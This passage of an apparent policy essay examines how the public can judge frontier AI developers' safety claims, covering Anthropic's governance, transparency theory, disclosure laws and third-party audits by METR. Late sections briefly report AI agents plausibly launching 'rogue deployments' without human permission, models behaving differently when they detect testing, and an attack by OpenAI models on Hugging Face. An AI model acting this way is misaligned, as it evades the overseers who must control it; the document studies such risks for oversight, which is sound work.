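People who agree on all the facts about a model can still disagree about whether to release it, and further testing could not settle who is right. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, which comes to 100 expected deaths, and is certain to speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives. Someone who counts only expected lives would release it. Others might refuse because they think one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or because the people at risk are not the patients who would benefit.

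Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Evidence can always mislead, so anyone who accepts a claim has to consider how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Douglas's example in *Science, Values, and Citizens* is a dispute over whether certain pesticides harm bees at the doses found in fields. People who care most about bees will want to restrict the pesticides on weaker evidence than people who care most about crops. On her account, people may use their values to set the standard of proof, but not to choose the result or make up for a lack of evidence.

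Suppose one person thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one. She should favour release only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 10, because at 1 in 10 the two mistakes are equally bad in expectation (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad should insist on a chance below 1 in 100. If both read the same report and conclude that the chance is 5 per cent, the first will call the model safe enough and the second will not.

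A developer is likely to be closer to the first person, because it loses sales whenever it holds back a safe model, but other people suffer most of the harm if it releases a dangerous one. Its experts may report the evidence honestly and still set a lower standard of proof than the public would want.

Douglas concludes that it can be rational for people to rely on experts who share their values, because those experts will weigh the possible mistakes in the same way. Kahan and his colleagues found that people tended to trust scientists on their own side, and Douglas's argument partly defends this habit. But the argument applies to experts who read the evidence competently and disagree about whether it is enough, so it does not justify denying that a well-qualified opponent is an expert.

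Technical expertise does not settle these value judgements. Schroeder points out in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that scientists rarely get much training in ethics or politics. AI researchers may have thought longer than most people about the trade-offs in releasing a model, and can describe the consequences better. But better judgement would not by itself give them the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a woman who is excellent with money and whose friend wastes his. She would manage his savings better than he does, but she still has no right to take them over.

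In Schroeder's view, the public should have a say in how confident officials must be before they offer Covid vaccines, but a democracy should not vote on whether the vaccines prevent infection. By the same reasoning, the public could have a say in how sure Anthropic should be that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a weapons specialist, but a vote cannot establish whether it can.

He also argues that scientists who have invited the public to make value judgements may ignore the answer only when it conflicts with the foundations of democracy. If people wanted a drug trial to doubt Black patients' reports of pain but believe white patients', the researchers should refuse, because a majority's authority rests on the equality of citizens. If people cared little about animal welfare, the researchers would have to accept it, even if the public was badly wrong. He does not let scientists refuse just because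 they strongly disagree, since deferring to people means little if one does it only when they are right. He also rejects an exception for serious moral errors, because scientists disagree about what those are, and their own values would end up deciding.

Schroeder writes about research, not companies. If his rule applied to frontier developers, they could not dismiss the public's caution just because they found it timid, but they should disregard the public's tolerance of a risk if people accepted it only because it would fall on a minority they disliked. The rule is less helpful when people are divided or undecided, a case Schroeder sets aside. Many Americans have no settled view of particular AI models, so someone would first have to find a fair way to turn their views into a decision.

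### Who controls Anthropic?

Citizens can examine some legitimacy claims without this difficulty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to keep the company focused on benefiting humanity, has the power to elect a majority of the board. If that power is real, people other than founders and investors have the last word on who directs the company. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the papers needed to sell shares to the public, which made much of this claim easy to check.

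Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of Anthropic shares. The public can buy only Class A. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Holders of Class A shares divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they own, so the co-founders' company can outvote them even if they all vote together. Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

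If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which never expires and lets it elect four of the seven directors. The founders' share lets them elect the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published three weeks before the filing, described an earlier arrangement in which common shareholders elected two of those three directors and investors with preferred shares elected the third.

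The claim about the trust is formally correct, since four is a majority of seven, but the trust does not fully control all four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article, one of the four directors is "designated". If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust therefore controls three seats outright, the founders control three, and the employees may decide the seventh.

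Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He expected the trust to run the company only once enough founders had left. The trust's position was even weaker in October, because one of its four board seats was empty. The remaining six directors could split three to three, and under the rules that loops described, the chief executive, who is also a founder, would break the tie.

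Anyone can also look up the trustees. The four in office in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may not matter much if its main job is to choose capable directors, but it matters more if the public expects the trustees to notice when a safety claim is wrong.

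It is harder to find out how secure the trust's power is. On 7 October, loops wrote that the agreement governing the trust was not public and that the trust did not have to make public filings. The company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so any means of dissolving it had to be in that agreement. Outsiders who cannot read it do not know who could dissolve the trust or what that would require. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also called the trust opaque.

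It is also hard to tell exactly what Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity commits it to. Anthropic is a public benefit company, a legal form that allows directors to put safety ahead of profit and protects them from investor lawsuits for doing so. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on that promise. Permission to sacrifice profit for safety is useful, but a citizen cannot tell from it whether the directors will do so.

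The trust does better on Lazar's condition of procedure than on his condition of authority. It places some limit on the founders, and the public knows who the trustees are, unlike the secret constables. But the sitting trustees fill vacancies themselves, and neither voters nor their representatives have a say. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not solve this, because Anthropic's shareholders are not the same people who bear the risk from its models. It might make matters worse, since the founders' 50.1 per cent also protects them from investors who prefer higher profits to safer models.

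A citizen would learn more from how the trustees use their power than from the rules that grant it. She would want to know whether they have ever blocked or removed a director over safety, and why they did not ask for an outside review of the August risk report.

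## When does published information help people judge?

Meaningful transparency is disclosure that its audience can find, understand, check and act on, so a company can publish a great deal without being meaningfully transparent. A record of how Anthropic's trustees voted, for example, would help a citizen only if she could do all four.

In her 2002 BBC lecture *Trust and Transparency*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. A company can publish thousands of accurate pages and still leave its readers with a false impression. Publicity may even make documents less honest. In a passage that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen quotes in *Transparency is Surveillance*, O'Neill warned that people who know the public will read their words may "massage the truth". A head teacher, for example, may write a reference so bland that an employer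 learns nothing from it.

O'Neill wants speakers to communicate in ways their audience can assess. She belonged to a group of scientists and scholars who applied this idea to research data in 2012. The group's chair, Geoffrey Boulton, said in the Royal Society's *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress* that evidence must be "accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable". *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), also from inside the group, warned that large-scale disclosure usually fails this test. Preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of a research budget.

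Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is easy to find and partly understandable, but a layperson cannot assess its conclusions about biology. She could assess a list of the outside testers, what Anthropic paid them and whether they were free to publish, because she could look them up and ask them whether it was accurate.

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is the standard work on laws that make companies inform the public. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the book's central idea as being that disclosure works when it changes what consumers do, and this in turn changes what companies do. Information is most likely to change what people do if they see it while they are making a decision. Diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window as they decide whether to go in, but few would visit a government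 office to read the inspector's report.

AI safety fits this account badly. Someone choosing a chatbot could compare safety grades, but the risks also affect people who aren't choosing a product, such as those who might die in an engineered pandemic. They can use the information only as voters, campaigners or perhaps employees.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency. One is that it can be disconnected from power, so people who learn about a harm may be unable to stop it. Aula and Erkkilä draw on their work in *AI and transparency* (2024) and add that AI systems often lack a "critical audience", people with the knowledge and resources to challenge what they see. They also warn that selective transparency can give users a false sense of security. This could happen if a developer published many pages of reassuring information but left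 out its worst incident.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists developed a more hopeful argument around 1980. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that competition can push companies to disclose everything about their products even when no law requires it, as long as disclosure costs little and buyers can verify it.

Imagine five AI developers that have each measured the yearly chance that their model will cause a serious accident. The chance is 1 per cent for A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 4 for D and 5 for E. Customers want the safest model and know this range, but not which developer has which result.

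If all five stay silent, customers assume that each has the average risk, 3 per cent. A and B are safer than that, so they publish. The average among the silent developers is now 4 per cent, which makes C look worse than it is, so C publishes too. The average for D and E is 4.5 per cent, which is higher than D's actual risk, so D publishes. Only E is still silent, and customers correctly infer that its risk is 5 per cent.

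Economists call this process unravelling. It would be very useful to a layperson, because she could assume that any result missing from a safety report was as bad as it could be, without needing to understand the tests.

The argument works only if customers can check what developers publish. Otherwise E can also announce a risk of 1 per cent, and customers learn nothing from the announcement. Most safety claims are hard to check. Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's RNA test or watch its specialists plan attacks, so a developer with a worse model could publish a similar account.

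How much readers can infer from silence also depends on whether safe developers have other reasons to stay silent. Suppose a developer with a bad test result always redacts it, while one with a good result redacts it 60 per cent of the time to keep the test secret. A reader who initially thought good and bad results equally likely should conclude from a redaction that the chance of a bad one is 62.5 per cent (1 ÷ 1.6). If the developer with a good result redacted it only 5 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 95 per cent. Real security concerns therefore make it harder for readers to tell when a company is hiding a bad result.

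Jin and colleagues review several other reasons for silence. A seller may avoid testing its product so that nobody can ask for the result. It may also withhold good news this year because customers who had seen it would notice if the seller had nothing to report next year. Some of the highest-quality sellers may feel they have nothing to prove. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant grades, found that the better A-grade restaurants were among those that did not display their grades, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out.

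The most worrying of these possibilities for AI safety is that a developer has avoided a test. Readers can guard against this only if they know which tests a careful developer would have run. A common list of tests would help them do so, even if laypeople never read the results.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Unravelling fails if the audience is too trusting, even when the information is verifiable and developers have no good excuse for silence. In the example, customers might keep assuming a risk of 3 per cent for any developer that published nothing. D and E would then stay silent and seem safer than they are.

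Jin and colleagues tested this with 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, one player (the sender) saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player (the receiver), who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

In theory, unravelling should have led every sender with a number above 1 to reveal it. About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or 5 did so, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence was the better choice for them, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers knew that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers.

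Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still naive as receivers a few minutes later. Players converged on the predicted behaviour only when they both switched roles and learned the true number after each of the 45 rounds. Showing them general statistics late in the session on how often senders disclosed each number did not have the same effect.

The public gets very little feedback of this kind about AI developers. Anthropic's biological filters had been back on for months before the public learned that they had been off, and the public may never learn what most redactions hide. The experiment suggests that people who get so little feedback will be too generous in judging what developers withhold. But the players had no prior opinion of one another, while most Americans already distrust AI companies. Some people may therefore assume the worst about everything withheld, which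 is also a mistake when a redaction protects the public.

### The case of the restaurant grades

For years the best evidence that simple disclosure works came from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display on cards. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

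Fung, Graham and Weil made these restaurant hygiene grades their model of good disclosure because they were simple and diners saw them at the right moment. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted similar grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates they identified about adopting grades.

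The researchers had trusted the earlier result and hoped to build on it with an experiment in Seattle. When they extended the hospital records from five years to 26, they found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the cards were introduced. The original method also found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used a more complete statistical model.

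Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that illness had fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it does not explain why admissions began to fall years before the policy. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, and it leaves little reason to believe that the grades prevented illness.

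Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on inspection scores and customers. Later evidence supports the idea that diners use grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study in San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert for the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced intended purchases by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

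Like the experiments with AI certification labels, these studies show that people respond to simple information when they see it. But their response does not necessarily make a product safer, because a company may improve only what the inspector measures. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that report cards on heart surgery had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected their patients. An AI developer could likewise improve its grade by choosing tests that its models pass.

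### Can openness make experts worse?

Nguyen objects to transparency even when the audience pays attention. Experts often act on reasons that only people with training and experience can appreciate. If experts must justify every decision to the public, they will be tempted to invent reasons the public can understand. Or they may stop making decisions they cannot explain to the public, which Nguyen thinks is worse because the public then loses the expertise it was relying on. He accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he thinks the dilemma has no neat solution.

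When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it gave its human testers' judgement more weight than the automated scores. If the company had committed to a rule that anyone could check, such as a fixed score, the model might well have crossed the threshold. The rule would have produced the wrong result if the testers had noticed a weakness in the model that the scores missed, but it would have been a useful safeguard if Anthropic was looking for a reason to release the model.

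One reply to Nguyen is that experts can give their reasons to other experts. A biologist who cannot explain a judgement to a voter can usually explain it to another biologist, and the public can learn whether the second biologist agreed. Experts can then still use their full expertise, but the public has to trust the reviewer. Another reply is that his argument is strongest for experts who have no stake in the answer. A developer judging its own product has a large conflict of interest, and the larger the conflict, the more expertise it is worth giving up to expose bias.

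Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, made a different objection in 2018. He argued that many people wrongly believe scientists follow a fixed method, never take short cuts and keep personal judgement out of their work. If these people see how scientists work, they may conclude that something is wrong when nothing is. In 2009, for example, hackers stole emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. One researcher had written of using a "trick" to present some data, and many readers took this as proof of fraud. Several inquiries found no fraud, but critics had already made wide use of the emails.

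Incident reports from AI developers could have the same effect on a reader who imagines that a safe company has no incidents.

John's argument is a reason to explain how science works, but a weak reason to hide it. In a reply to John, *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Their reasons included fears about the patients that had no evidence behind them. Experts who withhold information for people's own good may misjudge those people, who will have a new reason for distrust if they find out.

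John's case also depends on the experts already being trustworthy. If they are, openness can only lead people away from a correct opinion of them. Nobody can assume that an AI developer is trustworthy, because that is what the public is trying to judge.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues examined laws that make AI companies describe their training data, and found three gaps that can also affect disclosures about safety.

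The mismatch between what a law is for and what it makes companies publish has been called the specification gap. For example, California's AB 2013 makes developers state whether their training data includes personal information. A woman who wants to know whether the data includes hers would need to search it, and no current law gives her that right. Safety frameworks can have the same gap. Readers can learn from a published threshold what the developer considers too dangerous, but not whether its model is past that point.

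Lawmakers may also have failed to ask what people want to know. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) argued that disclosure laws should start from this question, since people often lack the background to understand the information they receive. On Pamuk's view, people would mainly need to hear who gains and who loses.

The enforcement gap appears when nobody checks the disclosures. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues show that the labels have a poor record in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this random checking, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The penalty for breaking AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation, while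 a company that breaks certain transparency rules in the EU's AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information, or every company may behave the same way, leaving customers no better option. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more of them began to list it, because they were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than for declaring too little. Shoppers with a sesame allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

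AI developers could do the same with warnings. If announcing that a model might be dangerous had no consequences for the developer, every developer could say so about every model, and readers would learn nothing. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability was informative partly because its framework required expensive safeguards at that level.

### What the indices and ratings measure

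Few people will read several companies' documents and compare them, so some organisations do it for the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

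Part of the fall in scores may come from the scoring itself, because the researchers changed many questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set a higher standard for several. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

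Companies usually published the results of their safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so even an expert reader would not know how much to trust the scores.

A high score on this index does not mean that a company's models are safe. Many of the questions concern data, computing power and energy use, and a company with a dangerous model could answer them all candidly. IBM's score of 95 is a reason to think that more openness is commercially possible, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to build the most capable models.

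The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute's letter grades for AI companies are as easy to use as restaurant hygiene grades, but restaurant grades come from inspectors who visit the kitchen. The institute relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledged that it could not verify what companies said and had to assume that their official reports were true. It also had trouble telling a company with poor safety from one that discloses little, and it could not assess how well companies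 protect their model weights.

The index, published in July, listed Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", a kind of safety filter, among the industry's constructive efforts. Its reviewers had only the evidence available by 3 June, so they could not have known about the gap in the company's biological filters, which it disclosed in August. Their grades summarise what the companies have disclosed, so a serious failure that a company kept secret would not lower its grade.

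The grades also reflect values. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Readers who share these priorities can reasonably give the grades more weight than readers who don't. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered, so small differences between companies' grades mean little.

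The index is more useful when its reviewers summarize public evidence. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anyone who doubts this can compare the old and new pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the finding to a wider audience and noted that governments had not yet put a durable alternative in place.

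### What the law now makes developers publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some of these previously voluntary disclosures. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest rules cover frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

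When these companies release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

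New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which they may redact on grounds similar to California's. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, so the public will not see them. From 2027 California will publish an anonymised summary, but this will not help people compare companies.

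These laws narrow the specification gap for questions about conduct, because a citizen can see what a company promised, when it changed the promise and what reason it gave. The laws do less for claims about risk, because the company writes the summary of its own tests and chooses how much detail to include. Under the rule on redactions, a reader learns whether the company says it removed text to protect her safety or its own trade secrets, but she cannot tell whether that reason is true.

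SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In theory this helps unravelling, because a developer with a dangerous model would take a legal risk by copying a safer rival's claims. How much it helps depends on the chance of being caught. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies under the strictest rules. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

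### Who can use which documents?

A layperson can directly use documents that show what a company promised and did, such as successive versions of a safety framework and the dates in incident reports. She can also use the names of outside testers, the terms on which they worked, and the rules about who can stop a release. This information helps her judge the company more than it helps her judge its models.

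Test scores, descriptions of methods and long safety arguments are mainly for researchers. Publishing them helps laypeople if independent specialists read them, are free to criticise them and have enough time to do so before the next model replaces the one they are studying. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure laws with journalists, academics and non-profit groups in mind, because complete disclosures would overwhelm most consumers.

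Journalists can help the public by finding the important details in documents that almost nobody else will finish. The Next Web, for example, pointed out that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for biological weapons and that the company's trust had not asked for an outside review. Both facts came from public documents and are easy to understand once someone has found them.

Rivals have the expertise to spot a weak claim and a commercial motive to expose it. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, accusing it of exaggerating the pomegranate content of a drink, while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. AI developers could police each other too, but they may prefer not to if they share the same weaknesses. Neither rivals nor journalists can check a test result that the developer has redacted.

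## How do auditors and regulators see what the public cannot, and what do they report?

An intermediary is an auditor, evaluator, regulator or citizen panel that sees evidence the public cannot and reports a judgement on it. It can sometimes check a redacted test result that a journalist cannot. What the public gains depends on how much the intermediary saw and how much of that it was allowed to publish. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what an audit can find and how much of that reaches a lay reader.

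### One claim, from the company to the newspaper

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A sustained doubling is part of Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Some people in the field fear that AI will one day build more powerful AI by itself, so quickly that it could end in catastrophe.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the August report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which was accurate but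 did not show how close the company was to its own warning threshold.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews. They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

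They could not measure the pace of research directly, so they used an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were.

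METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and guessed about 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, a pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. The same calculation for the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4, well above double. Even people with far more access than the public could not be sure whether AI had at least doubled Anthropic's pace.

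Anthropic then reviewed METR's text and could redact anything that was not already public. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they might help rival companies move faster. Withholding them benefits Anthropic, and it also benefits the public if faster rivals would make the world more dangerous.

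METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the missing evidence matters, which an ordinary redacted report would not show. They still cannot check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR wrote that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

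In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR had drawn a similar distinction in May. Among other criticisms of the February report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers would have needed both the criticism and the conclusion to understand METR's assessment, since the criticism alone might have suggested that the model was dangerous.

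Most people heard about the November findings from the news, if at all. AP (2026) began its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair summary of METR's best guess, but it leaves out the range of estimates, the redactions and the fact that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. A reader would probably mistake it for a measurement.

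### What a full audit would cover

METR examined one claim in depth. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed much broader audits, covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check whether the company's statements were true and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

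The proposal covers whole companies because a safe model can become dangerous if the company is badly run. Auditors would look at how a company uses its models internally, how it protects them and who makes safety decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system, such as one with the wrong scope, could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

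The proposal grades audits by depth, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

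Auditors get more access at higher levels, which may include the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. By this standard, METR's access at Anthropic went beyond AAL-1 because it included interviews and a good deal of internal data. But METR's review covered one question about research speed, far less than the company-wide review that AAL-2 requires.

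A lay reader could use an audit's level without understanding the audit itself. If she sees that an audit was at AAL-1, she knows that its verdict depends on the accuracy of much of what the company told the auditors.

Audits also go out of date, because a company may change its model or safeguards within days. The proposal would therefore have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would be withdrawn automatically once those conditions no longer held. Auditors would monitor some systems continuously and return after a major release or incident. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text.

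### Testing a model, looking inside it, or questioning the staff

The easiest way to examine a model is to give it tasks and see what it does. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. They tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Outside testers can apply their own methods and don't have to rely on the company's account of the results. But they often get limited access to the model, little information about it and too little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

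Until recently, outside evaluators also tended to arrive when the company had finished the model and was about to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious damage while the company is still using it internally.

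Evaluators can learn more by looking inside the model. They may read its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or study the patterns of numerical activity that produce the answer. If they find a pattern that appears when the model detects signs that it is being tested, they can suppress it, run the test again and see whether the model behaves worse. This work requires the developer's cooperation and rare skills, and a lay reader cannot check it.

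Records and interviews show what the company does with the model. For eleven months, the filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. An outsider who tested the public version of Claude would have found the filters working. Examining the model itself would not have revealed the fault either, because the fault was in a setting outside it. An auditor who listed every place where people could use Claude, and asked for proof that the filters were running in each, might have found the fault in an afternoon.

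Records are also limited because the company wrote them. Staff can point out what is missing, but they may not know or may be afraid to say. A good auditor would therefore use all three methods and look for places where the findings conflict.

### What evaluators may see and what they may publish

In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI systems inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the systems could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

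METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report in May. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

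It had also let each company leave the project silently at any point before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, nobody outside the project would have known. The report's findings on the four companies may therefore be more favorable than they would have been if no company could leave.

METR disclosed these terms itself. It also said that it depended on good relations with the companies and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although the public might have found those more useful than anything else in the report.

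Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had gone further and started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This makes the team's members embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and see almost as much as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions. That power mattered in the November assessment, where METR published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for it.

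OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too, in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors with separate tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
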